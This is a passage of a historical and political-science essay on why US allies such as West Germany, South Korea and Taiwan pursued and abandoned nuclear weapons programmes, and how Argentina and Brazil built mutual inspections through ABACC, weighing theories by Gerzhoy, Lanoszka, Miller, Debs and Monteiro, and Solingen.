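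West Germany had about the strongest protection the United States has ever given an ally. Hundreds of thousands of American troops were based there, and German forces had physical access to some of the American nuclear weapons. But Bonn could not be sure this would last, because President Eisenhower wanted to bring troops home and hand more of Europe's defence to the Europeans. *Stuck Onshore*, a 2024 study of why he failed, explains that the Soviet Union might have attacked West Germany to stop it from becoming a serious military power, and that America's allies knew this. Building a bomb would therefore have been most dangerous to West Germany itself, in the years before the weapon was ready.

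In *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, Gerzhoy argues that West Germany pursued the bomb from 1954 to 1969 despite American protection, and stopped only after the United States threatened to withdraw that protection. The United States also offered West Germany a substitute, a part in a planned NATO nuclear fleet. When President Johnson dropped the plan in the mid-1960s, West German interest in a bomb revived.

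West Germany signed the NPT in November 1969 and ratified it in 1975. American pressure helps explain why no German government tried to build a bomb alone, but it does less to explain when West Germany signed. The previous coalition had been divided over the treaty, and Willy Brandt's new government signed within six weeks of taking office.

### Why Park Chung-hee wanted a bomb

American-led forces had saved South Korea from the North in the war of 1950–1953. By the late 1960s General Park Chung-hee, who had seized power in 1961, had about 50,000 soldiers fighting beside the Americans in Vietnam. In January 1968 North Korean commandos tried to kill him at the Blue House, his official residence, and within days North Korea captured an American intelligence ship, the USS *Pueblo*. In 1969 it shot down an American reconnaissance plane. The United States did not retaliate with force for the loss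 of the ship or the plane.

In 1969 President Nixon announced what became known as the Nixon Doctrine. The United States would keep its treaty commitments, including its nuclear ones, but would ask its Asian allies to do more of their own fighting. That August Nixon told South Korea's president, Park Chung-hee, in San Francisco that the United States would not reduce its commitments, and Park left believing that the American troops would stay. Within several months Nixon was telling Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, to cut the force in Korea by half. *Atomic Assurance* (Lanoszka 2018) describes these exchanges. In 1971 the United States withdrew 20,000 of its 63,000 troops from South Korea, including one of its two divisions there. That same year Nixon made his opening to China without consulting Seoul.

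The number of American nuclear weapons in South Korea hardly changed in these years. Lanoszka concludes that allies judge a security guarantee mainly by the ground troops behind it. American soldiers near the border would fight from the first day of a war, but a president could decide not to use the nuclear weapons.

Historians disagree about when the weapons programme began. Lanoszka dates feasibility studies to 1970 and the programme itself to 1972, the year after the division left, which is the order the security model predicts. In *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb*, Hayes and Moon (2011) rely on a declassified CIA report from 1978, according to which Park authorised work on weapon design in December 1974. Until then, the design effort had consisted of one physicist and an explosives technician. By the end of 1974 Park had other reasons to feel threatened, since a pro-North assassin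 had killed his wife and South Korean troops had found tunnels under the border. But his officials were already trying to buy plutonium technology abroad in January 1972, so he probably wanted at least the option of a bomb soon after the division left.

### Project 890 and the French plant

The Agency for Defense Development, a military research body, ran the programme under the code name Project 890. By mid-1976 it had more than 250 people working on a missile but only about 50 on a nuclear warhead. According to the CIA, the warhead group suffered from quarrels and incompetence and made little progress. Park had made the decision alone after a vague briefing, and nobody wrote a study of the pros and cons of having nuclear weapons. The agency exaggerated its abilities to get a bigger budget. Sagan's domestic politics model predicts such exaggeration, although here the demand for the weapons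 came from the head of state.

The CIA also judged that Park had approved developing the capacity to build a bomb, as a precaution that carried a tolerable risk, but had not decided to produce weapons. Project 890 therefore falls between hedging and pursuit.

South Korea still needed plutonium. When its officials approached American and Japanese companies about reprocessing in January 1972, opposition from Washington ended the talks. In May they turned to France, which had stayed out of the NPT and whose atomic energy commission sold technology abroad to help pay for its own work. Choi and Lee (2024), in *The Falling-Out of Nuclear Suppliers*, trace the deal through Korean and American archives. France and South Korea signed a memorandum in October 1974, and in April 1975 South Korea contracted with the French company Saint-Gobain Techniques Nouvelles for a reprocessing plant. It also negotiated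 with Belgium for a plant to make fuel from plutonium and uranium, and with Canada for power reactors and an NRX research reactor, the type India had used to make the plutonium for its 1974 test.

South Korean officials called the French plant a training facility too small to matter. In October 1975 American diplomats told the South Korean ambassador, Hahm Pyong-choon, that the plant could separate 20 kilograms of plutonium in a year of uninterrupted operation. That would have been enough for about three bombs like the one dropped on Nagasaki. Hahm conceded that the point was "devastating".

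### How Washington found out

In July 1974 the departing American ambassador, Philip Habib, reported a "visceral feeling" in his embassy that most senior South Korean defence planners wanted to be able to produce nuclear weapons eventually. His evidence was little more than conversations and a newspaper editorial. One Korean diplomat had revealed that the defence ministry and the Korean intelligence service opposed ratifying the NPT.

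Better evidence came from South Korea's purchases. In late 1974 a French diplomat told the head of the US arms control agency that France was negotiating to sell reprocessing plants to South Korea and Pakistan. Kissinger's aides warned him that Park had told Korean journalists he had ordered scientists to build atomic bombs by 1977. The embassy then reported a "strong presumption" that the government had begun the first phases of a weapons programme. Burr (2017) published many of these cables in *The United States and South Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976*.

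American estimates of when South Korea could have a bomb ranged from 1980 to the mid-1980s. Washington thus had several years to stop the sale of one plant, a task that would have been harder if South Korea had been able to build the plant itself. Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, finds that states with civilian nuclear programmes are no more likely than others to seek or acquire weapons. He argues that this is because such programmes attract monitoring that can reveal weapons work, and because they make a country more vulnerable to sanctions. Both reasons applied to South Korea, which by 1978 had invested about five billion dollars in reactors, mostly with American loans.

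### Loans, suppliers and the alliance

In March 1975 the State Department told its embassy in Seoul that the United States wanted to discourage South Korea from developing a nuclear explosive or a missile to carry one. The new ambassador, Richard Sneider, advised a "direct, early, and firm" approach.

South Korea had signed the NPT in 1968 but not ratified it, and Canada would not sell it power reactors until it did. Park approved ratification on 7 March 1975, and South Korea ratified in April. Sneider had also been pressing for this, but the Canadians told his embassy that Park had acted largely because of the reactor sale. Research published by the Wilson Center supports their account and finds that Seoul did not regard ratification as the end of its military plans. South Korea also signed the contract for the French plant in April.

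Saigon fell at the end of April. In June, Park told the *Washington Post* that South Korea would have to develop its own nuclear capability if the United States removed its nuclear umbrella. Choi and Lee think he was using the programme to bargain for a firmer guarantee.

American officials disagreed about how to respond. Two National Security Council staff members pointed out that stopping the plant would not remove South Korea's motive, because its government wanted long-term nuclear guarantees that the United States could not give. State Department officials wondered whether Kissinger, by then secretary of state, was afraid of pressing an already nervous ally too hard. He approved the pressure that summer, once France and Canada had accepted the American view.

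The United States began by warning South Korea that it could lose $249 million in American credits, which it was counting on for a second reactor at Kori, on its south-east coast. According to a memorandum obtained by the National Security Archive, the chairman of a House banking subcommittee had warned that the loan was unlikely to go ahead unless Seoul gave up the reprocessing plant. On 8 September Sneider told the acting foreign minister, Lho Shing-yong, that South Korea was risking the loan and possibly future American support for its nuclear energy programme.

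Lho refused, saying that cancelling was "impossible" if South Korea was to keep its credibility with France, and that Japan was doing the same thing without having joined the NPT. The comparison with Japan came up at nearly every meeting. Sneider reported that South Koreans deeply resented the difference in treatment. He told them that Japan did not share a heavily armed border with North Korea, which was true but did little to persuade them. Lho refused again that autumn.

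The threat to the alliance is harder to document. The memorandum on the loan also warned that a Korean reprocessing plant would affect Washington's ability to justify the security relationship at home. In December Kissinger ordered stronger pressure, first on the prime minister and then, if necessary, on Park. According to Hayes and Moon, the Americans directly told senior Blue House officials and ministers that the programme threatened the alliance. The most important conversation may have been between Park and the defence secretary, James Schlesinger, in August 1975. When Burr wrote, the US government was still withholding part of what they said about nuclear weapons.

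Whether the plant was built depended as much on France as on South Korea. President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing wanted American help with missiles and computers, but Gaullist politicians and officials defended nuclear exports. To avoid a fight with them, he asked President Gerald Ford to persuade the South Koreans to cancel. A French official had already said that France would not object to cancellation if someone covered Saint-Gobain's costs. Giscard withheld his approval through the autumn, and in December the company told the South Koreans that he doubted their purposes were peaceful. Meanwhile, Canada was delaying its reactor agreement with South Korea.

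South Korea cancelled the French contract in January 1976. History News Network's *Canada, France, U.S. Cooperated to Halt Seoul's Nuclear Ambitions* reports that Kissinger agreed with the Canadian foreign minister that the allies had delivered a "knockout blow". Choi and Lee argue that Seoul used the contract to get as much as it could from the United States, then gave up when it realised that France would not deliver. On their account, American pressure worked largely by changing French policy. This helps explain why South Korea resisted the threat to its loan for months and then gave in within a few weeks.

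### Carter's withdrawal plan and the end of the programme

Project 890 outlasted the French contract by almost a year. Yoon (2008), in *Park Sought to Develop Nuclear Weapons*, cites Korean foreign ministry files showing that Park dropped the plan in early 1976, but the CIA dates the suspension of the whole programme to December 1976.

Hayes and Moon attribute the suspension to heavy American pressure, the weapons team's poor performance, the lack of an immediate need for a bomb, and Park's growing confidence in American protection. In August 1976 North Korean soldiers killed two American officers at Panmunjom, on the border. The United States responded with warships, daily B-52 flights and a high alert, which was more than Park expected. Hayes and Moon consider such demonstrations of commitment the main reason he backed down. If so, reassurance and coercion probably reinforced each other,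 because Park had more to lose from a break with an ally that had just shown it was ready to fight.

Accounts differ on who in Seoul changed their minds. The CIA reported that from late 1975 the foreign ministry, the economic planning board, the national electricity company and O Won-chol, Park's adviser on heavy industry, turned against the programme because it endangered the alliance. If the CIA was right, this supports the domestic explanation of how coercion works. In other accounts, O protected the weapons work or helped hide it from the Americans. Hayes and Moon leave the question open.

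President Carter then nearly undid the result. He had campaigned on withdrawing American ground troops from South Korea, and six days after taking office in January 1977 he ordered a plan for removing American nuclear weapons too. By May, South Korean officials and newspapers were openly discussing a national bomb. In September, the Agency for Defense Development resumed work on its missile.

As far as the CIA could tell, Park did not restart the nuclear part of the programme. In June 1978 its analysts found no evidence of weapon design, enrichment, reprocessing or stockpiling. They thought the public talk of a bomb was meant to reassure South Koreans and make Carter reconsider the troop withdrawal. Carter abandoned the withdrawal in 1979 after removing only a small part of the force. Hayes and Moon argue that Carter's officials had opposed the plan for broader strategic reasons, so the hints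 about a bomb gained Park little and reduced Washington's trust in him. A joint command set up in 1978 also reassured Park, because it would involve American forces in any Korean war from the start.

The head of Park's intelligence service killed him in October 1979. General Chun Doo-hwan, who took power afterwards, badly wanted recognition from the Reagan administration because American support would strengthen his new and unpopular dictatorship. So in 1981 he cut back the nuclear research institute and scrapped what remained of the weapons and missile programmes. Lanoszka notes that South Korean scientists still carried out some plutonium research in the early 1980s that broke the safeguards rules.

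### Taiwan

Taiwan turned towards nuclear weapons after China's first test in 1964. In 1974 the CIA concluded that Taiwan was running its small nuclear programme "with a weapon option clearly in mind" and could make a device in about five years. According to the Taipei Times (1999), an official of Taiwan's Atomic Energy Council claimed that its plutonium laboratory could produce only about 15 grams a year. At that rate Taiwan would have needed more than five centuries to accumulate the 8 kilograms that the IAEA assumes a first bomb requires, but US officials were more worried about what Taiwan might build next.

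In September 1976, after international inspectors raised the alarm, Premier Chiang Ching-kuo promised that Taiwan would not reprocess spent fuel. But in 1977 inspectors detected new attempts to use spent fuel from a research reactor, according to The Diplomat's *Declassified US Attempts to Rein in Chiang Ching-kuo's Nuclear Ambitions* (2016). In April of that year Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, told him that Taiwan had closed a heavy-water reactor project and a laboratory for handling radioactive material, as the Taipei Times (2007) reported from declassified papers. Burr (2007) describes the US campaign as mostly secret and successful, but the United States had to confront Chiang every year from 1976 to 1978.

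The United States recognised Beijing in 1979 and ended its defence treaty with Taiwan a year later. Taiwan secretly continued its weapons research. In January 1988 Colonel Chang Hsien-yi, a leading nuclear engineer on the project and a CIA informant, defected to the United States. His information led Washington to press Taiwan to shut the programme down, according to Cheung's CNN report, *How a CIA informant stopped Taiwan from developing nuclear weapons*. Chang later told Focus Taiwan that he had fled because he feared ambitious politicians might use the weapons.

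By 1988 the United States had no treaty with Taiwan that it could threaten to break. But Taiwan still depended on American arms and could hope for help only from the United States if China attacked. The long gap between Chiang's promise and the shutdown suggests that Washington could get assurances more easily than it could verify them. It needed an informant inside the programme to learn what its diplomats and the inspectors had missed.

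### Why promises may need threats

Gerzhoy based his theory of alliance coercion mainly on the West German case. A threatened state can never be sure that its protector will defend it, now or in twenty years, so it has reason to want both a guarantee and a bomb. To make it choose, the protector must threaten to withdraw its forces if the state continues its nuclear programme and promise to keep them there if it stops. The promise is essential because a government that expects to lose its protection anyway gains nothing by obeying. Whether the threat succeeds depends on how much the ally relies on the protector's military strength.

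Miller reviewed this work and found its argument convincing but imprecise about the promise. Gerzhoy emphasises troops and consultation on strategy but does not say how much of either an ally needs. In West Germany, the offer of a share in NATO's nuclear forces also seems to have mattered, since Bonn wavered again when Johnson withdrew it.

Lanoszka questions whether threatening to abandon an ally would stop it from seeking a bomb if fear of abandonment made it want one. He expects economic and technological pressure to work better. The records of 1975 give him some support, since American diplomats made their threat about the loan more explicitly than any other. Yet South Korea defied that threat for months, and if the CIA was right, the officials who turned against the bomb did so out of concern for the alliance.

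Lanoszka also warns against generalising from South Korea, which was poor and dependent and whose programme had barely begun. Washington treated Japan more gently. It largely refrained from using its leverage over Japan's nuclear plants, and economic sanctions would have hurt the American economy too.

The historian Francis Gavin treats these cases as part of a much longer campaign, arguing in *Strategies of Inhibition* (2015) that the United States has gone to extraordinary lengths since 1945 to slow, stop and reverse the spread of nuclear weapons. He ranks this aim alongside containing the Soviet Union and promoting open economies as a pillar of American strategy. In *History and the Unanswered Questions of the Nuclear Age* (2019), he adds that new evidence of US pressure on friends as well as enemies undermines the usual account of the NPT as a grand bargain. If he is right, states accepted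 the treaty more because the United States pushed hard than because the nuclear powers promised to disarm.

His thesis covers a great deal, but American policy was less consistent than it implies. The United States offered to help France with the missiles that would carry French nuclear weapons in return for French cooperation in preventing a South Korean bomb. The Ford administration evidently thought that a better French arsenal would help against the Soviet Union, while a South Korean one would endanger the region.

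### Why sanctions look weaker than they are

Nearly a dozen countries started nuclear weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, but only a couple did so afterwards, according to *Nicholas Miller*, Brown University's profile of the political scientist. In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), Miller attributes the fall to laws Congress passed in the late 1970s, which made the threat of sanctions credible. He argues that from then on sanctions deterred other states from starting programmes, though they failed to stop those already under way.

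His argument rests on a selection effect. Once a government expects sanctions, it will start a weapons programme only if it can withstand them or wants the bomb badly enough to accept the damage. Most governments that depend on American trade, loans or arms therefore do not start one. The United States then imposes sanctions on the few governments that go ahead, which are the least likely to give in. A researcher who looks only at those cases will conclude that sanctions do not work, because they leave out the governments that were deterred by the threat of sanctions.

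South Korea and Taiwan began their weapons programmes before governments had learned to expect such penalties. Until 1974, American policy had encouraged the spread of reprocessing technology. South Korean presidential staff noted that Israel was receiving American military aid despite suspicions about its nuclear work, and concluded that Washington would eventually tolerate a Korean capability too. Miller asked why, under Gerzhoy's theory, an ally would begin a programme that its protector was going to make it abandon. South Korea did so because it misjudged how far the United States would go.

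Lanoszka objects that Washington pressured South Korea and Taiwan quietly, so other governments may have learned little from it. He is right about the diplomacy, but the press had reported the dispute over the French plant by late 1975, and the American laws were public. Deterrence also leaves few traces in the archives, because governments that never started a programme seldom recorded why. Miller's claim therefore depends heavily on comparisons across many countries.

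### Willingness and opportunity

Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro include the enemy's choices in their theory as well as the ally's. In *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation*, they argue that a state needs both willingness and opportunity to get the bomb. It is willing when it faces a grave threat and no ally offers reliable protection. It has the opportunity when its own forces or an ally's protection can deter its enemies from attacking before the bomb is ready. In *Nuclear Politics* (2016), they use this theory to explain why so few countries have built nuclear weapons.

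An enemy will attack a state to stop it from building a bomb if the enemy would lose more from the bomb's existence than from the war. If the state is weak and alone, the enemy might lose less from a war, so it attacks. If a great power would join the state's defense, the enemy might lose more from a war, so it holds back. An ally's protection therefore gives a state the opportunity to build a bomb, but also reduces its reasons for wanting one. Weak states without allies often want a bomb but cannot safely build it.

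The protector makes a similar calculation. If its ally gets the bomb, the protector has less influence over the ally and runs a greater risk of being drawn into a nuclear war. It applies pressure when these losses outweigh the harm that doing so would cause to its own interests. Withholding a reactor loan from South Korea did the United States very little harm, whereas sanctions on Japan would have done a lot.

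Whether the protected state gives in then depends on how much it trusts the guarantee. As another example, suppose that without protection a state would expect to lose 50 to foreign threats while it builds a bomb and another 50 afterwards. The programme costs 20, and a finished bomb would remove all of the later danger. Let *q* be the probability that the guarantor would fight. The bomb is then worth (1 − *q*) × 50, because it helps only where the guarantor would have failed to fight. If the guarantor leaves as soon as the programme starts, the state loses protection worth *q* × 50 during the years of building.

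| Chance that the ally would fight | Value of the bomb | Net gain if the ally stays | Net gain if the ally leaves | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10 | −10 | −50 | The state never starts |
| 50% | 25 | +5 | −20 | It starts, but stops when threatened |
| 20% | 40 | +20 | +10 | It builds despite the threat |

With these numbers, a threat to leave changes the outcome only when *q* is between 30 and 60 percent. Below that range, the guarantee is worth too little for its loss to matter. Above it, the state does not want a bomb anyway, though governments in real danger are rarely so sure of an ally. For the threat to work, the guarantee must be credible enough to be worth keeping, and the protector must be able to withdraw it. If the ally believes that the protector is bound to stay, it can build a bomb and keep its protection, much as Britain and France did.

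The same arithmetic can be used to answer Lanoszka's question about threats of abandonment. A threat works when the ally will lose protection only if it continues its programme. Carter's plan was risky because it would have removed troops even if South Korea complied. In the example, the state would build weapons despite the threat if *q* fell from 50 to 20 percent. Park did not restart the weapons work, so either his confidence never fell that far or the economic cost, which the example leaves out, still deterred him.

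Miller thinks West Germany is a serious problem for Debs and Monteiro's theory. The United States shared West Germany's only grave threat, the Soviet Union, and protected the country about as firmly as one state can protect another, so the theory implies that Bonn should have had no interest in a bomb. Debs and Monteiro could reply that German leaders doubted whether the protection would last. But outsiders often infer such doubts from a government's pursuit of a bomb, and it is circular to then use the doubts to explain the pursuit. The evidence is better for South Korea, because Park complained about the US troop withdrawals before his officials sought plutonium.

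### Whether the pressure depended on the treaty

Advocates of the norms model can accept nearly all of this history and still argue that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) gave American pressure much of its force. To stop the French plant, the United States needed Canada to withhold reactors, France to give up the sale and Congress to hold back a loan. India's 1974 test had embarrassed Canada, which had supplied the reactor that produced the plutonium, and the Canadian parliament was already asking questions about South Korea. By the end of 1975 the main exporters, including France, had agreed on guidelines for sensitive nuclear sales. In a State Department cable released by the National Security Archive, the basic issue was whether South Korea would give adequate assurance that it intended to observe the NPT.

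South Korean officials also argued on the treaty's terms. They never claimed a right to nuclear weapons in these talks, but said that the plant was for research, that inspectors could visit it and that Japan was receiving better treatment. Because they had to deny the plant's purpose, they were easier to pressure than a government that could defend its purpose openly.

The NPT did not forbid South Korea's planned plutonium plant. South Korea had ratified the treaty by September 1975, when the IAEA's board approved a safeguards agreement for the plant. When a South Korean official offered to admit American inspectors too, the State Department's Myron Kratzer replied that the effectiveness of safeguards was not the main concern. Washington did not want a plutonium plant in South Korea at all. This demand went beyond the treaty, and Washington got its way because it controlled loans, fuel and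 troops that South Korea needed.

The NPT also cannot explain why the United States was already restraining West Germany in the early 1960s, because the treaty did not yet exist. It seems to have mattered more in the 1970s, when it helped the United States bring other suppliers into the campaign and gave inspectors access to plants in Taiwan. South Korea and Taiwan both kept working on weapons after ratifying the treaty, so its rule alone did not stop them.

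## 1968–1998: Argentina and Brazil open their programmes to each other

Unlike South Korea and Taiwan, Argentina and Brazil refused to join the NPT until the 1990s, yet neither built a bomb. By the time both had joined, each country's inspectors had been checking the other's nuclear plants for years. The United States had no troops in either country that it could threaten to withdraw, so it could not pressure them as it had pressured South Korea.

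Much of the evidence comes from a meeting in Rio de Janeiro in March 2012, where former diplomats and nuclear officials from both countries went through declassified cables with historians. Mallea, Spektor and Wheeler (2015) published the transcript as *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation*. They warn that the participants tended to remember the cooperation as smoother than the cables show. Both governments have long cited its success when resisting more intrusive outside inspections, so the participants had a reason to praise it.

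### Two programmes outside the treaties

In June 1968 the UN General Assembly endorsed the NPT by 95 votes to 4, and Argentina and Brazil were among the 21 states that abstained. They thought the treaty's unequal terms were discriminatory, and suspected the great powers of wanting to keep countries like theirs out of the nuclear industry.

The Treaty of Tlatelolco was harder to reject on those grounds. Latin American governments negotiated it themselves and opened it for signature in Mexico City in February 1967. Its rules apply equally to all members, who may not test, make or acquire nuclear weapons or let anyone station them on their territory. In a separate protocol, the nuclear powers promise not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against the members.

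Argentina signed the treaty but did not ratify it. Brazil ratified it in 1968, but on condition that it would not take effect until every eligible state had joined. Most other members waived this condition. Both countries also insisted that the treaty allowed "peaceful nuclear explosions", for example to dig canals. Such a device would differ from a bomb mainly in what its owner intended to do with it. Adolfo Saracho, who worked on the treaty as a young Argentine diplomat, recalled planning a joint strategy with his Brazilian colleagues against American pressure that reached them through Mexico.

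By the late 1970s both countries had military governments, and both were working secretly on enrichment. Argentina's atomic energy commission, which the navy controlled, built a pilot plant at Pilcaniyeu in Patagonia. It used gaseous diffusion, in which compressors push uranium gas through porous barriers that the lighter uranium-235 crosses slightly more easily. Argentine officials described the plant as a response to the Carter administration, which had suspended supplies of enriched uranium for a reactor Argentina was building in Peru. In 1979 Argentina also began a pilot reprocessing plant at Ezeiza, near Buenos Aires.

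Brazil first tried to buy the technology. In 1975 West Germany agreed to supply eight power reactors and an enrichment process, all under IAEA safeguards, but the United States later persuaded West Germany to withhold the most sensitive parts. From 1979 the Brazilian armed forces ran a "parallel" programme without safeguards, much of it in secret. They bought centrifuge parts and blueprints in Europe and small quantities of highly enriched uranium from China. Most of the money came from a deal that exchanged Brazilian uranium concentrate for Iraqi oil. The army, navy and air force each had their own laboratories and budgets. *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation between Brazil and Argentina* (Spektor 2015) attributes this division to rivalry over scarce money rather than strategy.

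### Whether anyone decided to build a bomb

In August 1986 the newspaper Folha de São Paulo reported that the Brazilian air force had drilled two shafts for nuclear tests at Serra do Cachimbo, in the north of the country. Brazil told Argentina that the shafts were for nuclear waste, and that it had kept them secret because environmental groups would object. Few people are likely to have believed this. In September 1990 a new president, Fernando Collor, held a public ceremony at Cachimbo to mark the site's closure. That month his science minister, José Goldemberg, revealed that the armed forces had given Collor a secret 50-page plan for a nuclear weapons programme.

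Some Brazilian officers clearly wanted a bomb, and General Leônidas Gonçalves publicly called for one in 1985. It is less clear whether any president approved one. Etel Solingen, a political scientist who studied both countries, wrote in 1994 that parts of the Brazilian military had run a programme with weapons applications. Spektor, who had access to more documents, finds that supporters of a bomb never won much political support. He writes that the navy, which won the struggle for money and authority, argued against weapons because it wanted reactors for submarines. In 1983 the CIA found no evidence of a Brazilian weapons programme.

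Spektor admits that documents about Brazil's programme are scarce, and the three rival armed services, working in secret, may have left few records of their intentions. On the available evidence, Brazil was hedging, and part of its air force went further than its presidents had agreed to. The evidence that Argentina decided to build a bomb is even weaker, and the political scientist Jacques Hymans argues that its leaders never wanted one. Argentina may have kept the Pilcaniyeu plant secret to preserve a weapons option, or to finish it before the United States could obstruct it.

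### From a dam to a nuclear agreement

The most serious dispute between the two countries in the 1970s was over water. Brazil and Paraguay were building Itaipu, a huge hydroelectric dam, on the Paraná River a few kilometres upstream from Argentina, which had its own plans for the river. Luiz Felipe Lampreia, then an adviser to Brazil's foreign minister, recalled that the Brazilian military considered Argentina its most likely opponent in a war.

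The two countries' nuclear officials got on better than their diplomats and generals. Between 1967 and 1979 the nuclear officials or the foreign ministries tried four times to reach a nuclear agreement, three of them on Brazil's initiative. But President Ernesto Geisel of Brazil decided in 1974 that nuclear talks had to wait until the dispute over the Itaipu dam was settled. In 1977 Paul Findley, a US congressman, suggested that the two countries inspect each other's plants. Brazil's foreign ministry rejected the idea at once, but Argentina liked it and raised it repeatedly in the following years.

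In October 1979 the three countries settled the river dispute. Argentina accepted Brazil's plans for the dam, and Brazil accepted Argentina as a party to the treaty on the use of the river. In May 1980 Brazil's president, General João Figueiredo, visited Argentina, the first Brazilian head of state to do so since 1935. He and General Jorge Videla signed the first nuclear agreement between the two countries, which provided for technical cooperation but not inspections.

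This agreement made it easier for Brazil to handle a surprise in November 1983, when Argentina's outgoing military government announced that it could enrich uranium at Pilcaniyeu. The government had first informed Figueiredo in a personal letter. A diplomat at the Brazilian embassy in Buenos Aires concluded that the plant's power supply was too small to run the compressors for enrichment on any significant scale. Brazil's nuclear establishment then worked harder on its own enrichment project, but Mallea and colleagues found no sign that Brazilian officials saw the Argentine plant as a military threat.

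### Presidents at secret plants

Raúl Alfonsín became president of Argentina in December 1983, after the collapse of military rule, and put his foreign ministry in charge of nuclear diplomacy. A few months later Roberto Abdenur, a Brazilian diplomat, unofficially suggested that the two governments jointly renounce nuclear explosions. Argentina agreed, but Brazil's foreign ministry had to withdraw the idea because nobody else in its government supported it. In March 1985 Alfonsín proposed that the two countries inspect each other. Brazil refused, but later agreed to a working group.

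Alfonsín first met José Sarney, Brazil's new civilian president, at Foz do Iguaçu in November 1985. When he arrived, Alfonsín offered to visit the Itaipu dam with Sarney immediately, to show that the old quarrel was over. The presidents declared that their nuclear programmes were peaceful. Some distrust remained, because Brazilian military aircraft had left their routes the previous month to fly over Pilcaniyeu.

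Alfonsín then invited Sarney to Pilcaniyeu, and Sarney visited in July 1987. Rex Nazareth, the head of Brazil's nuclear commission, advised Sarney not to return the invitation because he expected one visit to lead to demands for more. In September, Sarney sent his adviser Rubens Ricupero to tell Alfonsín, ahead of the public announcement, that Brazil could now enrich uranium too. Ricupero later said it was "as if we had tied the game". Brazil's nuclear establishment had resisted any agreement that might keep the country behind Argentina, but became easier to persuade once Brazil had caught up. Alfonsín visited the Brazilian enrichment plant at Iperó in April 1988, and Sarney visited Ezeiza that November.

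Mallea and colleagues give much of the credit to personal trust between the leaders. Ricupero described Sarney's friendship for Alfonsín as sincere, but the two men had no common language and were in touch only occasionally. Both also had political reasons to meet. Sarney had become president only because the president-elect, Tancredo Neves, died before taking office, and his visits abroad helped him assert himself over the generals. Alfonsín also had an unruly army. These shared problems probably did as much as friendship to keep the talks going.

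In November 1990 their successors, Carlos Menem and Collor, signed a declaration on a common nuclear policy. They renounced nuclear explosions of any kind and agreed to set up mutual inspections. They also promised to negotiate a joint safeguards agreement with the IAEA and to bring the Treaty of Tlatelolco into force for both countries.

### How the mutual inspections work

Experts from Argentina and Brazil met five or six times in 1990 to write the rules. A Brazilian participant, quoted in ISIS's *Afternoon Session*, recalled that they wanted any company or institute handling nuclear material to have the same rights and duties in both countries. They had expected the two national commissions to inspect each other directly, without a new agency or any role for international inspectors.

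An agreement of July 1991 created the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC), based in Rio de Janeiro. The agreement came into force that December. According to *ABACC's Records Auditing Procedures* (1997), it covers all nuclear materials in all nuclear activities in both countries, so neither government could exempt a plant because a military service ran it. The agency's tasks include designating the inspectors and evaluating their findings, according to NTI, an American organisation that works on reducing nuclear risks.

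Argentines and Brazilians inspect plants in each other's countries. According to ABACC, inspectors first go to the agency for a briefing on the plant and to collect their equipment and metal seals. The plant's operator accompanies them throughout the visit. They check the operator's accounts against the material they find, and the seals show whether anyone has opened a container since the last visit. Afterwards the inspectors write a report, return any unused or removed seals, and enter their data in the agency's database. The system covers two enrichment plants in Argentina and three in Brazil.

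An inspector from a rival country has good reason to look carefully, and each side learns from the visits what the other can do. But outsiders might worry that the two governments would agree to overlook each other's violations. In December 1991, Argentina, Brazil, ABACC and the IAEA therefore signed the Quadripartite Agreement, which also gives the IAEA the right to inspect and draw its own conclusions.

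Brazil's lower house approved the inspection agreements only in late 1993, under heavy pressure from the foreign and economic ministries. In 1994 Argentina ratified the Treaty of Tlatelolco and Brazil waived its condition, so the treaty bound both countries. Argentina joined the NPT in 1995 and Brazil in 1998.

### Solingen's theory of coalitions

Solingen's *The Political Economy of Nuclear Restraint* (1994) had already proposed part of the theory of coalitions that Sagan found missing from the domestic politics model. She wanted to explain why industrialising states that had kept their nuclear intentions ambiguous later gave up that ambiguity, often without any change in the threats they faced.

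Her answer starts from economic policy. In such states, a liberalising coalition wants to open the economy to foreign trade and investment and reduce the state's role. It typically includes exporters, large banks, firms that can survive without protection, skilled professionals, the finance ministry and the central bank. An inward-looking coalition wants to keep protection and state industry. It draws on firms that compete with imports, state employees, unskilled workers, politicians who hand out jobs in state companies and, often, the armed forces. In some regions, religious or ethnic radicals join it.

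A liberalising coalition has two reasons to give up an ambiguous nuclear programme. First, since the 1970s, a state that refuses full inspections may lose access to technology, loans and markets under American laws and agreements among suppliers. This gave businesspeople who had never thought about nuclear policy a stake in it. Second, the programme strengthens the coalition's domestic opponents, because it supports large state enterprises and gives military and scientific bodies money that the finance ministry cannot control.

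An inward-looking coalition has the opposite incentives. Foreign penalties hurt it less because it does not depend on foreign investors. The nuclear programme gives the coalition's supporters jobs and contracts, and resisting foreign inspectors is popular with them.

If Solingen is right, nuclear policy should change when one coalition replaces the other, even if threats stay the same. A stronger liberalising coalition should break more fully with past policy, and a dictatorship that favours open markets should be more willing to accept restraint than an elected nationalist government. The neighbours need not trade much with each other, because the argument depends on each one's ties to the world economy. Solingen claimed that no nationalist coalition had endorsed a nuclear-weapon-free zone in any state that had considered a nuclear option since the 1960s. She called the relationship probabilistic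 and left open why one coalition defeats another.

### Economic policy and nuclear policy compared

Her account fits the beginnings of both programmes, but the later evidence is more mixed. In the early 1950s Juan Perón in Argentina and Getúlio Vargas in Brazil protected national industry, distrusted foreign capital and wanted independent nuclear capabilities. Perón announced that Argentina had mastered nuclear fusion, relying on a false claim by an Austrian physicist he employed.

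| Period | Economic policy | Nuclear policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1976–1983 | Argentina tries market reforms; Brazil builds state-backed industry with foreign loans | Both begin secret enrichment, and sign a cooperation agreement in 1980 |
| 1983–1989 | Both try mixed remedies for inflation and debt; Brazil suspends debt payments in 1987 | Presidents visit secret plants; Brazil refuses mutual inspections and continues its parallel programme |
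| 1990–1992 | Menem and Collor open their economies and sell state companies | Both renounce nuclear explosions and create ABACC |
| 1992–1994 | Menem continues; Itamar Franco, Collor's successor, courts nationalists | Brazil's congress approves inspections slowly; the Treaty of Tlatelolco takes effect for both |
| 1995–1998 | Menem and Fernando Henrique Cardoso favour open markets | Argentina and then Brazil join the NPT |

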